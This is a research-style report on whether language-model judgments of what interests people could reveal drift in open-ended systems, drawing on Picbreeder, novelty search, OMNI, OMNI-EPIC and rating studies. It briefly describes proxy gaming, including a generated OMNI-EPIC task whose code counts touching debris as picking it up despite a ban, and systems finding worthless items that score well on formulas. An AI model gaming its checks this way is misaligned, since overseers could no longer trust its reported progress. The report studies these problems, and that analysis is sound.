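# Can language models' judgments of what interests people show when an open-ended AI system is drifting?

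## What is drift in an open-ended system, and why not measure distance from the starting goal?

An open-ended system is software, sometimes with people taking part, that is meant to keep producing new and meaningful things without a final goal. These can be images, training tasks for a robot, game worlds, theorems or research questions. Much of the idea comes from artificial life, a field that tries to reproduce in software the endless invention of natural evolution. Such systems usually keep an archive, a growing store of items that later work can build on. Some are stepping stones, items that make a later discovery reachable, often without resembling it.

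A system with no end goal can drift, either by filling its archive with small variations on what it already has or by producing things that nobody cares about or can follow. Some recent systems ask a language model whether each new item would interest a person, and the same judgments might show when a system is beginning to drift. No published experiment seems to have tested this use, so the case for or against it has to rest on related evidence about how models make these judgments and what happens to systems that rely on them.

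### An example: Picbreeder

Picbreeder, a website that opened in August 2007, is the example researchers in the field use most often. A visitor saw fifteen computer-generated images and picked the ones they liked, and the site bred fifteen new images from those. After some rounds, the visitor could publish the result, and anyone else could continue breeding from it, which the site called branching. A small neural network drew each image by computing each pixel's shade from its position and its distance from the centre. The breeding algorithm, NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), started with very simple networks and added nodes and connections over the generations, so the images could grow more intricate as people built on each other's work.

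The Picbreeder site had no goal of its own, and its users wanted different things. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) report in *Picbreeder* that after three years users had published over 7,500 images, 88.1% of which began as branches from an earlier image. The average published image took about 151 generations, although a single user's session averaged only about 20. Stanley writes in *The Picbreeder Experiment* that after seven years the site held almost 10,000 images from over 1,000 users.

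The Skull is one of the best-known of these images. *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (Woolley and Stanley, 2011) shows its ancestors over 74 generations, which look like a crescent, a donut and a dish. The people who picked those shapes liked them for their own sake and were not looking for a skull.

### Trivial, incomprehensible, irrelevant

Whether an archive like this still holds anything new depends on who is looking at it. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, build the onlooker into their definition. For them a system is open-ended relative to an observer, and only if that observer finds the sequence of items both novel and learnable. Suppose the observer has seen every item up to time t and tries to predict the item that will appear at a later time T. Write ℓ(t,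 T) for the error of that prediction and E for its average over chance. The two conditions are then:

- Novelty: for every t and every T > t there is a still later T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

The first condition, novelty, means that if an observer stops learning today, some later output will always be harder to predict. The second, learnability, means that seeing more of the history always helps the observer predict what comes next. A television showing random static fails on novelty, because the observer soon learns that it is static, and only chance remains unpredictable. A television that somebody keeps switching to arbitrary new channels fails on learnability, because earlier channels don't help predict the next one. The same output can pass for one observer and fail for another. Hughes and colleagues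 give the example of a system that keeps designing new aircraft. A student of aerospace engineering finds the designs new and can learn from them, a mouse can't learn from them, and a superintelligent alien may find nothing new in them.

Drift is a lasting movement of a system's output away from what people find worthwhile or can understand. Hughes and colleagues do not use the term, but their conditions help distinguish kinds of drift when people are the observer. Drift into the trivial is a failure of novelty. The items still differ from one another, but people have learned the pattern and are no longer surprised. Something close to this happened with AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training.

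When a system drifts into the incomprehensible, its output is no longer learnable for the observer. Hughes and colleagues point out that an average Go player at some stage stops learning from the games of AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human, while an expert can keep learning for longer. The observer's memory can also be the limit. Someone who reads ever harder encyclopedia articles but has forgotten what a derivative is will get little from the article on the chain rule. Hughes and colleagues treat this as a safety problem as well as a practical one, because people cannot oversee work whose significance they don't grasp.

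Irrelevance is harder to fit into the definition. Hughes and colleagues warn that in a domain as broad as mathematics, a system may "rabbit-hole" into obscure theorems. A patient specialist might find these theorems novel and learnable forever, but they are irrelevant because most people don't care about them. The definition can account for this only through the choice of ℓ, which determines what features of an item the observer wants to predict and so, in effect, what the observer finds interesting. Hughes and colleagues leave that choice open, so detecting drift into the irrelevant requires a separate account of what people find interesting.

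### The case against measuring distance

Most open-ended projects start from something, such as a written brief or a seed set of tasks. A simpler way to detect drift would be to compute how far each new item is from that starting point and raise an alarm when the distance keeps growing.

One problem with measuring distance from the starting goal follows from the definition of open-endedness. If t is fixed at the start of the run, the novelty condition requires new items to become less and less predictable. Prediction error and distance between items are different quantities, as Hughes and colleagues note, but in practice they will often rise together. A distance measure would then flag drift in a system that is working properly.

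Another, older problem is that closeness to a goal can be a poor guide to reaching it. Engineers who want a search program to reach a goal normally score each candidate by how close it comes and keep the closest. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that for many goals this score is deceptive, meaning that following it is unlikely to uncover a path to the goal. Their example is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. Pulling the fingers apart looks closest to freeing them, but it only tightens the tube. To get free, a person must first push the fingers together, which seems to trap them more. A search that scored moves by closeness to the goal would discard that push, although every solution requires it.

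Lehman and Stanley tested an alternative that they had first described in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008). Novelty search ignores the goal and rewards a candidate for behaving differently from what came before. The program describes each candidate's behaviour as a point in some space, finds its k nearest neighbours μ₁ … μₖ among the current population and an archive of past novelties, and scores it by the average distance to them:

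ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σᵢ dist(x, μᵢ)

A high score means that the candidate is in a region that few earlier candidates have reached. If the score exceeds a threshold, the candidate enters the archive, and later candidates have to differ from it too. For example, when a simulated two-legged robot is learning to walk, a score for distance covered may reward the robot that falls furthest forward, which probably doesn't lead to walking. Novelty search rewards falling in a new way, and once the archive holds the various ways of falling, a robot can earn a reward only by staying up for a while.

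In their main experiment, NEAT evolved networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze with dead ends that led close to the exit. One condition scored each robot by how near the exit it finished. The other, novelty search, scored each robot by how far it finished from where others had. Over 40 runs on a maze of medium difficulty, both methods always found a robot that could reach the exit, but novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average and goal distance needed 56,334. Novelty search also found smaller networks, with about 25 connections compared with 67. Random selection succeeded in only 21 of 40 runs, so wandering alone does not explain the gain. Goal distance still worked in this maze but took about three times as many evaluations, which is a milder failing than the argument might suggest.

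### Six images as targets

Woolley and Stanley got a starker result with Picbreeder's own images. They took six that users had already evolved and made each one a fixed target for the same algorithm and the same kind of network. The algorithm had already produced all six, so an inability to draw them could not explain a failure. The main change was that a program replaced the user and favoured images that matched the target in the grey value of each pixel and in the differences between neighbouring pixels.

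The search could try far more images than Picbreeder's users could, with 150 per generation instead of 15 and up to 30,000 generations. It ran 20 times for each target image, and a run succeeded if its best image scored above 0.75 out of 1 for similarity to the target. The table compares each original Picbreeder image with the average of its successful runs. Network size is given as the number of functions, then the number of connections, in the network that draws the image.

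| Target | Generations, original | Network size, original | Successful runs (of 20) | Generations, copy | Network size, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 6 / 5 | 14 | 3,774 | 19.5 / 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 7 / 7 | 11 | 3,500 | 20.3 / 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 10 / 16 | 1 | 4,840 | 18 / 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 9 / 12 | 0 | – | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 25 / 75 | 0 | – | – |
| Skull | 74 | 23 / 57 | 0 | – | – |

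Each failed attempt to reproduce the Skull image went through about 4.5 million candidates. The lineage that led to the original ran for 74 generations of fifteen images each, or about 1,100 images in total.

The successes were also flawed, because the networks for the two simplest targets were two to four times as large as the originals. Woolley and Stanley attribute this to the score, which rewards any small change that brings one part of the picture closer to the target, so the network accumulates patches and never captures the underlying symmetry. This matters in a system that builds on its own past results, because a patched-together item is a poor basis for later ones.

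Woolley and Stanley argue that a more accurate similarity score would have done worse. For about the first seven generations, the Eye's ancestors look nothing like an eye, so a score that measured resemblance to the Eye more accurately would give them lower scores. Only one run recovered the Eye. Its intermediate images resembled the Eye from early on, and it took 4,840 generations, compared with twelve for the original.

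The comparison has another weakness that this answer doesn't address. Any appealing image would have satisfied the Picbreeder users who found the Skull, whereas the re-evolution runs had to reproduce one image chosen afterwards. Free exploration would almost certainly miss the Skull if someone ran it again, and Woolley and Stanley concede that evolving it a second time from scratch is virtually impossible even for a person. So the experiment doesn't show that goalless search is a good way of reaching a chosen target. The Skull's ancestors matter more for a drift alarm, because a monitor that measured distance to "skull" would have classed the crescent and the donut as off course when they were the only route there.

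### Where goal distance works

Resemblance to the goal is a good guide when each real step forward also increases the resemblance. This was the case in one test from the re-evolution study. To check their score, Woolley and Stanley gave the search the correct network layout for the Simple target and let it adjust only the five connection weights. It then succeeded in 19 of 20 runs, at a median of 135 generations. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026), which replicates the Picbreeder site with models in place of its users, reports similar results for Picbreeder images. Gradient descent on a network with a predefined layout works well, and adding a search method that deliberately keeps a variety of good candidates also helps. Part of the 2011 failure was therefore due to the search method rather than the goal.

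Defenders of goal distance can fairly say that it works well for routine tasks, where people already know the structure of the answer and only the details remain. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that goal distance becomes a worse guide as the goal grows more ambitious, because the intermediate steps are less likely to resemble the goal. The Picbreeder targets fit this, with fourteen successes for the plainest image and none for the three most complex. It is also hard to tell in advance which kind of problem one has. To check whether resemblance to the goal tracks the number of steps remaining, one would already have to know the route, and an open-ended system is supposed to work on problems where nobody knows it.

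### Why novelty alone will not do

If distance from the goal misleads, one could instead reward the system only for producing new things. Novelty search did well this way in walled mazes, but the walls helped. They limit where a robot can finish, so after it has visited the easy places, it can only find new ones by reaching the hard ones. Lehman and Stanley themselves say the method suits domains that limit the possible behaviours and where people can readily say which differences between behaviours matter.

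Without those limits, a system can easily produce new things. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023), which describes a system that chooses training tasks for an agent, gives the example of an agent that endlessly rearranges silverware into slightly different patterns. Every pattern is new, and an archive that measures difference would admit each one that differed enough. Requiring the tasks to be learnable as well doesn't help much. A common way to do so is to track learning progress, the recent change in the agent's success rate on a task, but the agent can make real progress on one pointless arrangement after another. A more sophisticated formula for novelty is not an obvious solution either, since a system that optimises a formula tends to find worthless items that score well on it. Under Hughes and colleagues' definition, the silverware is much like the static on the television,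 because the details keep changing but the observer has nothing left to learn.

Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* explains that Picbreeder users rewarded what they found interesting, and that novelty search rewarded difference as a proxy for that. Novelty search keeps the crescent and the donut, which a measure of distance from the goal would discard, but it cannot distinguish them from the many other blobs that nobody would have picked.

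### Asking a model

Zhang and colleagues propose using a foundation model, a model trained on a very large body of human text or images, to judge what is interesting. They call a foundation model in this role a model of interestingness. It takes a description of what the agent can already do and predicts which further tasks a person would find interesting. People often write about what they find interesting or dull, and the hope is that a model trained on their writing has learned the distinction without anyone having to define it.

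Designers can use such predictions as a filter or as a monitor. When they are used as a filter, the scores determine which items the system keeps or works on. OMNI uses its model this way to choose which tasks the agent practises. When they are used as a monitor, the scores do not affect the archive. Someone records them over time and treats a lasting change as evidence of drift. Hughes and colleagues draw a similar distinction between an external observer, who stands outside the system, and a proxy observer, whose judgments affect what the system produces next.

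A filter that wrongly scores a stepping stone as dull removes it, along with whatever would have come from it, and no one will find out. The same mistake in a monitor only leads someone to check the archive unnecessarily. Picbreeder suggests how common such mistakes could be. Its visitors could rate images, and Secretan and colleagues class an image as top-rated if it had at least three ratings averaging 3.0 or more. Ratings had some predictive value, since top-rated images had 0.37 top-rated children on average, against 0.09 for images in general. Yet most top-rated images did not have a top-rated parent. Some of those parents may have gone unnoticed, since the average image received only 1.37 ratings, too few to qualify. A rule that kept only top-rated images would still have deleted those parents. Picbreeder kept every published image and showed eight at random on its front page on each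 visit, so someone might still pick up one that others had passed over.

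## How do OMNI and OMNI-EPIC judge what is interesting?

OMNI trains an agent by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries tasks repeatedly and gets a reward when it succeeds. The agent learns little from tasks it has mastered or tasks far beyond its ability, so OMNI has to keep choosing what the agent practises next. It uses a formula to estimate how fast the agent is improving at each task, and then a language model to judge which tasks are interesting. OMNI-EPIC, a later system, also uses language models to invent the tasks.

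### How OMNI measures learning progress

At regular intervals OMNI tests the agent on every task and records its success rate. Zhang and colleagues first correct this rate for luck. If the agent succeeds at a rate t_eval, and an agent that acts at random succeeds at a rate t_rdn, the corrected rate is:

t_norm = (t_eval − t_rdn) / (1 − t_rdn)

For example, if the trained agent succeeds 60% of the time and the random one 20%, the corrected rate is 0.5. OMNI smooths this rate over time to get p_recent, then smooths p_recent again to get p_gradual, which lags behind it. When the agent is improving, p_recent is above p_gradual, and the gap between them gives the learning progress:

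LP = |f(p_recent) − f(p_gradual)|, where f(p) = (1 − θ)p / (p + θ(1 − 2p)) and θ = 0.1

The function f magnifies differences between low success rates. Going from 0% to 10% raises f by 0.5, while going from 50% to 90% raises it by only about 0.09, so the agent practices a hard task a lot after its first few successes. Because OMNI takes the absolute value of the change, a task also gains weight when the agent is getting worse at it, so the agent returns to skills it is forgetting. OMNI then rescales the results so that most of the practice goes to the tasks with the most progress.

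### What OMNI asks the model

Most of the OMNI experiments use Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which the player gathers materials and makes tools. Here the model of interestingness was GPT-3. Its prompt describes a player who wants to "learn as many different skills as possible" and lists the tasks the agent already does well, followed by the candidate tasks. GPT-3 answers True (interesting) or False (boring) for each candidate.

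The prompt includes three worked examples before the question. In one, the agent can already collect wood, and the sample answers mark collecting one, two or three pieces of wood as False, and making a stone sword or placing a furnace as True. The other two follow the same pattern, so the examples show the model that repeats of a mastered task are boring. For BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent follows written instructions, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 and asked it to reason before answering. That prompt describes interesting tasks as "sufficiently different from the ones that it can already do" and at least worth learning. In its examples, tasks that only recombine mastered instructions count as uninteresting.

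OMNI repeatedly asks a language model which tasks are boring. It first takes the task with the highest success rate, say collecting wood, and adds it to a list of interesting tasks without consulting the model. It then tells the model that the agent does the tasks on this list well, and asks which of the remaining tasks are boring. In this example, the model marks collecting two to ten pieces of wood as boring. OMNI then adds the unlabelled task with the highest success rate, perhaps placing a table, to the list and asks again, until every task has a label. The model therefore judges tasks boring only in relation to those on the list, and is never asked whether collecting wood was worth doing in the first place.

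OMNI weights each task by learning progress, then multiplies the weight of boring tasks by 0.001. If 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones all showed the same progress, the agent would spend about 0.6% of its practice on the boring tasks, compared with about 86% without the multiplier. This is nearly as strict as deleting the boring tasks, but a mislabeled task stays in the pool, and OMNI labels the whole pool again at the next evaluation.

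### Results in three environments

In the game Crafter, Zhang and colleagues labeled the 15 tasks unrelated to survival as interesting. They added 90 boring tasks, all numerical repeats such as "collect 7 wood", and 1,023 impossible tasks, which the agent always failed by definition. They then compared OMNI with uniform sampling, which picks every task equally often, and with learning progress alone.

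BabyAI had 1,364 tasks, each a chain of up to five instructions such as going to an object or opening a door. The third environment, AI2-THOR, is a realistic 3D kitchen with no fixed list of tasks. GPT-4 proposed three new tasks at a time, based on what the agent could and couldn't do, and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. For example, when the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato, GPT-4 suggested slicing the potato, picking up the knife and finding the coffee machine.

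The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counts as learned at a success rate of 20% in Crafter and BabyAI, and 60% in AI2-THOR.

| Environment | Uniform sampling | Learning progress alone | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting and boring tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting tasks only | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 0 | 2 | 13 |

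In Crafter, the agent trained with OMNI also learned more of the boring tasks, roughly 68 against 46, although it hardly practised them. Presumably this is because an agent that has learned to mine iron once needs little more training to mine it twice. The gain in BabyAI is real but small, with the average success rate over all tasks rising from 0.59% to 0.75%.

The AI2-THOR result is harder to interpret. The two comparison methods used randomly generated tasks, such as a long sequence that ends with a spatula in a pot and a knife in the microwave, and most of these were too difficult for the agent. GPT-4 was instructed to propose tasks that were learnable as well as interesting. OMNI may therefore have done better largely because GPT-4 could judge which tasks the agent could learn, and it is unknown how much its judgments of what is interesting added.

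### Whose idea of interesting?

To test the model's labels, Zhang and colleagues replaced the model with an "oracle", a set of correct answers they had written themselves. In Crafter, the oracle gives full weight to the 15 interesting tasks and 0.001 to everything else. In BabyAI, it gives full weight to tasks with a single instruction, because the agents never got through even those. Agents trained with the model did about as well as agents trained with the oracle, and only one comparison showed a statistically significant difference. Zhang and colleagues conclude that foundation models can capture key aspects of what humans typically find interesting.

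The experiment does not fully support that conclusion, because nobody asked people what interested them. The experimenters picked the 15 tasks, generated the boring ones by a rule, wrote prompt examples that follow the same rule, and then wrote the oracle. Near-parity with the oracle shows that the model could apply a distinction they had already drawn. This evidence is also indirect, because the main comparison measures how well the agents learned, and agents might learn equally well from somewhat different labels.

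The distinction was also simple, since recognising "collect 7 wood" as a near-copy of "collect wood" doesn't require understanding people. Zhang and colleagues tried replacing GPT-3 with sentence embeddings, which turn each task description into a list of numbers so that similar descriptions get similar lists. A standard algorithm grouped the descriptions into clusters, and OMNI treated a task as boring if it shared a cluster with one already on the interesting list. In the main Crafter setting, this worked as well as the language model.

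The language model did help when the task set included compound tasks, such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe". The embeddings overrated how interesting these tasks were because their descriptions are longer and look unlike the originals. GPT-3 could identify that an agent with both skills gains little from using one after the other. Over shorter training runs, OMNI learned 96 tasks in this setting, compared with 67 for learning progress alone and 101 for the oracle.

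GPT-3 and the experimenters disagreed about whether synonyms were interesting. Zhang and colleagues added tasks that reworded existing ones, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood", and kept the same success condition. GPT-3 marked the synonyms as boring. The experimenters' oracle marked them as interesting because the agent did not understand language and had to learn each wording from scratch. The agent learned 302 tasks with learning progress alone, 307 with GPT-3's labels and 389 with the oracle's. When Zhang and colleagues added a note to the prompt explaining that the agent had no knowledge of language, GPT-3 changed its answers and the agent learned 393 tasks.

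The OMNI paper treats the original labels as a mistake caused by missing information, which is fair when the goal is to train an agent. But once the agent could collect wood, most people would probably find "gather wood" dull, as GPT-3's label said it was. The OMNI experiments reward what is useful for an agent to practise, which is different from what interests a person. Drift, as this report uses the word, concerns what interests a person.

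### OMNI-EPIC: a system that writes its own tasks

OMNI's Crafter and BabyAI agents could only choose from a list. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, removed the list by having language models write each new task as a program, including the simulated world it takes place in. "EPIC" stands for environments programmed in code. Their agent is a simulated R2D2 robot that can move, turn and jump. The archive starts with three task descriptions, and the system then repeats these steps:

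1. OMNI-EPIC picks a task from the archive at random and retrieves the ones most similar to it, using embeddings. It takes five that a robot has learned and five that a robot has tried and failed.
2. Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, reads these examples and describes a new task in words. Its prompt asks for something learnable and interesting.
3. The same model turns the description into Python code for the world, the reward and the test of success. If the code doesn't run, the model sees the error message and tries again, up to five times.
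4. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, compares the new task with the ten most similar ones in the archive and answers yes or no to whether it is interesting. OMNI-EPIC discards the task if the answer is no.
5. A robot trains on the task for two million steps, starting from the skills of a robot that has learned a similar one.
6. The success test determines whether the robot has learned the task. If it hasn't, the environment generator revises the task for another attempt. The archive keeps learned tasks and failed ones, with a label for each.

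Both the generator in step 2 and the judge in step 4 act as models of interestingness. OMNI-EPIC uses a separate judge because the generator sees only a handful of tasks and may repeat something from elsewhere in the archive. Faldor and colleagues compare this to a researcher who has an idea and then checks the literature. They also note that judging a solution is often easier for a model than producing a good one.

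The judge's prompt sets a low bar, because a new task counts as interesting if it meets any one of five criteria. It can be novel compared with the old tasks, "creative or surprising", "fun or engaging to watch", "useful according to humans", or not too easy for the robot. A close copy of an old task could therefore pass because it is fun to watch. The last criterion is about difficulty more than interest. The judge also answers only yes or no, so if the tasks slowly became less interesting, its answers might not change until some tasks failed all five criteria.

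A mistaken judgment does more harm in OMNI-EPIC than in OMNI. A task that OMNI labels boring keeps a thousandth of its weight, but one that GPT-4o rejects in OMNI-EPIC never enters the archive, so neither model is shown it when later tasks come up. Faldor and colleagues also describe a possible failure in which the generator keeps alternating between kinds of task that the judge rejects. They think this is unlikely in practice but say they can't rule it out.

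### What OMNI-EPIC produced

Training a robot takes about an hour per task, so Faldor and colleagues also ran the system for 200 iterations without training, assuming that the robot would succeed at every task. The tasks moved well away from the three starting descriptions and came to include football, delivering objects to containers, operating levers and crossing platforms that move up and down.

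Some of the tasks cluster closely together. In one group, the robot must fetch something and bring it back, but the setting changes from outdoors to connected rooms to two floors joined by a ramp, and the time limit changes from five minutes to three. Faldor and colleagues regard these as interesting variations that could make an agent more adaptable. Someone else might find them trivial, and the run contains no human judgments that could settle the matter.

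Another task has the robot clear a construction site by picking up bricks, metal scraps and planks and putting them into bins. The generator's published prompt states that the robot can't pick things up and forbids such tasks. In the code, touching a piece of debris counts as picking it up. A judge that relies on the task's description could therefore approve a different task from the one the robot would practise.

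In a shorter run with real training, the robots learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the judge rejected 1 more as uninteresting. One rejection in 23 could mean that the generator proposed mostly interesting tasks or that the judge had a low standard. The system adapted its tasks to what the robots could do. After a robot failed to push a box onto a moving platform, later tasks with platforms left out the pushing. After another failed to get through an obstacle course, the system produced one with fewer obstacles.

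OMNI-EPIC also built on tasks that robots had already learned. After they had learned to cross a rainbow-coloured bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, it proposed a rainbow bridge with both. The OMNI experiments, by contrast, defined a combination of two mastered tasks as boring. The cases differ because a bridge with both gaps and moving segments is harder to cross than the two bridges one after the other, whereas collecting wood and then making a pickaxe adds little. Still, whether a combination counts as interesting depends on how the experimenters phrase the prompt and which examples they choose.

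Faldor and colleagues repeated the short run with parts of the system removed. The comparison is with the 16 tasks learned by the full system:

| Change to the system | Tasks learned |
|---|---|
| Generator sees random tasks from the archive instead of similar ones | 5 |
| Generator does not see failed tasks | 7 |
| Prompt asks for interesting tasks but not learnable ones | 0 |

They show one run for each change, so the exact numbers may not mean much. The last result is still striking because a model told only to be interesting and to fill its worlds with many different objects proposed nothing the robot could learn. In a separate test over five runs, robots that built on earlier skills learned 63.2% of their tasks, compared with 36.8% for robots that started from scratch each time.

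Faldor and colleagues tested what the interest judgments contribute more directly by removing them. The generator's prompt no longer asked for interesting tasks, and the system skipped GPT-4o's check. They embedded all the generated tasks, reduced the embeddings to two dimensions, divided that space into a grid and counted the cells each version had reached. Across three long runs of each version, the full system reached significantly more cells, but the difference was not always significant in the short runs with training. The judgments therefore seem to make the output more varied. However, the count rewards difference, as novelty search does, so a cell full of worthless tasks adds as much to it as any other.

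### ANNECS-OMNI, the nearest thing to a drift measure

In 2020 Rui Wang and colleagues proposed a way to tell whether an open-ended system is still making progress, called ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A new task counts if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the agent when it appears and the system eventually solves it. An agent could raise this count forever by rearranging silverware, as long as each arrangement took some learning.

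Faldor and colleagues add the condition that a foundation model must find the task interesting, given the tasks already solved. They call the result ANNECS-OMNI. After N tasks it can be written as:

ANNECS-OMNI(N) = Σᵢ dᵢ · sᵢ · mᵢ

Here dᵢ is 1 if task i had a suitable difficulty, sᵢ is 1 if the system solved it, and mᵢ is 1 if the model labeled it interesting. Each is 0 otherwise. ANNECS is the same sum without mᵢ.

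ANNECS-OMNI comes closer to a drift alarm than anything else in the two papers, although it wasn't designed as one. The total can never fall, so drift would show only in how fast it rises. If ANNECS kept rising while ANNECS-OMNI levelled off, the system would still be producing tasks it could learn, but the model would no longer rate them as interesting, which would look like drift into trivial tasks.

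In five runs with training, ANNECS-OMNI rose steadily for OMNI-EPIC and stayed significantly higher than for both control versions, one without interest judgments and one without an archive. Faldor and colleagues take this as evidence that the system kept creating meaningfully new and interesting tasks for as long as their resources let them run it. However, ANNECS and ANNECS-OMNI were identical for OMNI-EPIC, because every task that met the first two conditions also met the third. The researchers interpret this as showing that all the learned tasks were interesting.

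The match could also come from the way the system selects its tasks. Before a task is counted, a generator instructed to suggest interesting tasks has proposed it, and GPT-4o has judged it interesting compared with its closest neighbours. For ANNECS-OMNI, a foundation model then makes much the same judgment again. The system has already removed most tasks likely to fail this test, so mᵢ is almost certain to be 1. The two counts would therefore stay close even if people had lost interest in the tasks, as long as the models still judged them interesting.

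This circularity also favours OMNI-EPIC over the version without interest judgments, whose tasks aren't screened for interest until the metric is calculated. It doesn't explain the whole advantage, because OMNI-EPIC also beat both controls on plain ANNECS, which doesn't use the model's judgments of interest. That result suggests that the full system produces more learnable tasks that robots go on to solve, but it doesn't show whether people find those tasks more interesting.

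Using one company's model to propose tasks and another's to judge them offers some protection, since neither model judges its own proposals. However, the two models probably learned from similar human writing and may miss the same problems. Zhang and colleagues expect any model of interestingness to show faults once a system optimises against it. For ANNECS-OMNI to work as a warning, a model that had no part in selecting the tasks, or people, would have to judge whether the tasks meet the interest condition.

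In OMNI-EPIC's study with people, fifty participants watched videos of the robot attempting tasks, read the descriptions and judged whether it had succeeded, not whether the tasks were interesting. They agreed with the automated success test 72.7% of the time. Because they disagreed with it in more than a quarter of cases, some of the tasks that ANNECS counts as solved probably were not.

### The same judgment for game states and research ideas

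Models can judge whether things much smaller than whole tasks are interesting. Go-Explore is a family of algorithms for games in which rewards are rare. It saves the situations, or states, that an agent has reached, returns to a promising one and explores from there. The original versions needed hand-written rules about what to save. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, for instance, they saved a state if the agent had reached a new place or held more keys. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) replaced the rules with GPT-4, which chooses the state to return to, picks the actions to try and decides whether each new state is "interestingly new".

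The prompt uses this phrase for a state that is new and either is relevant to the task or "could lead to further stepping stones". The model therefore has to recognise stepping stones directly, which OMNI's prompts don't require. The model can judge each state as it appears, or the system can save every state and have the model choose later which to remove. Lu and colleagues prefer the second method in large environments, where earlier discoveries can become irrelevant and clutter the archive.

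One of their tests was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Their system solved all 100 test problems within 150 operations and was on average 70.8% faster than depth-first search, a standard method that follows each line of calculation to its end before trying another. Anyone can check the answers, so this result avoids the circularity of ANNECS-OMNI. But the game has a fixed goal, so spotting that 6 and 4 are a promising pair, because 6 × 4 = 24, is closer to estimating the distance to a solution than to judging what would interest a person.

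*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that automates machine-learning research. Given some starting code, a language model proposes research ideas, runs experiments and writes papers for less than $15 each. The model gives each of its own ideas a numerical score for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. When it proposes a new idea, it sees the archive of earlier ones, which can include review scores from completed projects. The system also checks novelty by searching the scientific literature and discarding ideas that are too similar to published work, but it has no outside check on the interestingness score.

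A separate reviewer based on GPT-4o grades the finished papers. Lu and colleagues tested it on 500 real conference submissions, where it predicted whether each paper had been accepted or rejected with 65% balanced accuracy, a measure that gives equal weight to both outcomes. They report 66% for human reviewers, from an experiment at another conference. This result is evidence about the model's reviews of finished papers, not about the scores a model gives its own untested ideas.

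*SciNets* (2026), a more recent system that generates scientific hypotheses by linking concepts across papers, also has its language model rate the results. The paper describes these ratings as "not human-assessed" and warns against treating them as objective measures of quality. Across six research questions on subjects from ageing to climate, the average novelty score of the top three hypotheses ranged only from 0.78 to 0.89. If a model rates nearly all its own ideas as highly novel, its scores can show little about whether the ideas are getting better or worse.

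## How closely do models' judgments of interest match people's?

Unlike the OMNI and OMNI-EPIC experiments, a few studies have collected judgments of interest from both people and models. In the most detailed, *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked people and models to rate the same mathematics problems.

### Rating mathematics problems

Mishra and colleagues recruited 63 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. The invitation asked people to take part only if they found maths problems interesting. The researchers took eight problems from American school competitions and wrote a variant of each, for example with larger numbers or one step fewer. They also added two control problems, one of which asked for 28 + 13. Each participant saw ten of the 18 problems, thought about each for at least a minute, and rated from 0 to 100 how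 interesting and how difficult it was. Participants could interpret "interesting" however they wished.

Twelve models from five families then rated the problems 20 times each under nearly the same instructions. The oldest was Mistral 7B (2023) and the newest was GPT-5 (August 2025).

The researchers averaged the ratings for each problem and computed R² between each model's averages and people's. R² is the share of the variation in people's averages explained by a linear fit to the model's averages. The models scored between about 0.48 and 0.78, and the Mistral family did best.

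Since people disagree with one another, even a very good judge would not reach an R² of 1. To estimate a realistic ceiling, the researchers repeatedly split the human ratings at random into two halves and computed R² between the halves. The mean R² was 0.72, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.87.

The best model scored above this ceiling, which can happen even if it judges people's interests no better than people do. The split-half figure comes from comparing two small, noisy groups, while the model is compared with the steadier average of everyone. With only 18 problems, the interval also covers most of the models' scores. Almost any judge can tell that 28 + 13 is dull, and including such an easy case probably raised every model's R². The models broadly agree with the average ratings of people who like maths, but the study is too small to rank the models with confidence.

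### Matching the spread of opinion

Averages don't show how much raters disagree, so Mishra and colleagues also used the Wasserstein distance to compare the full distributions of people's and models' ratings. For two sets of equal size, this is the average gap between ratings when both sets are sorted from lowest to highest and paired in order. Suppose five people rate a problem 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and a model answers 50 all five times. Both averages are 50, but the gaps are 40, 20, 0, 20 and 40, so the distance is 24.

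Two random halves of the human ratings were 9.5 points apart on average. Mistral 7B was the closest model to the human ratings, at 12.4 points away, and the only one whose confidence interval overlapped the human one. GPT-5 was 21.2 points away, and OpenAI's o3 was the furthest at 21.9.

The oldest and smallest model did best, perhaps partly because of randomness. Its distance of 12.4 was measured at a temperature of 1.0, a setting that lets chance play a large part in the model's choice of words. At a temperature of 0.3, its distance rose to 19.0. Scattered answers can look like varied opinions even if the model cannot predict which problems divide people.

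Pooling the ratings of several models brought their spread closer to that of people's ratings. The researchers tried all of the more than 4,000 possible pools of two or more of the twelve models. The best pool combined the three Mistral models with o3. Its distance from people's ratings was 9.07, about the same as the distance between two halves of the human group. With so many pools and so few problems, a pool could do well by luck, so the researchers also chose pools using some of the problems and tested them on the rest. The distance stayed at about 9.1, although the best pool changed.

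Pooling models' answers helped only when the models differed from one another. GPT-5 and o3 together were still 20.6 points from people, and adding more models to the best pool tended to make it worse. A good pool shows only that the models' combined answers vary about as much as people's do, not that each model represents a real group of people.

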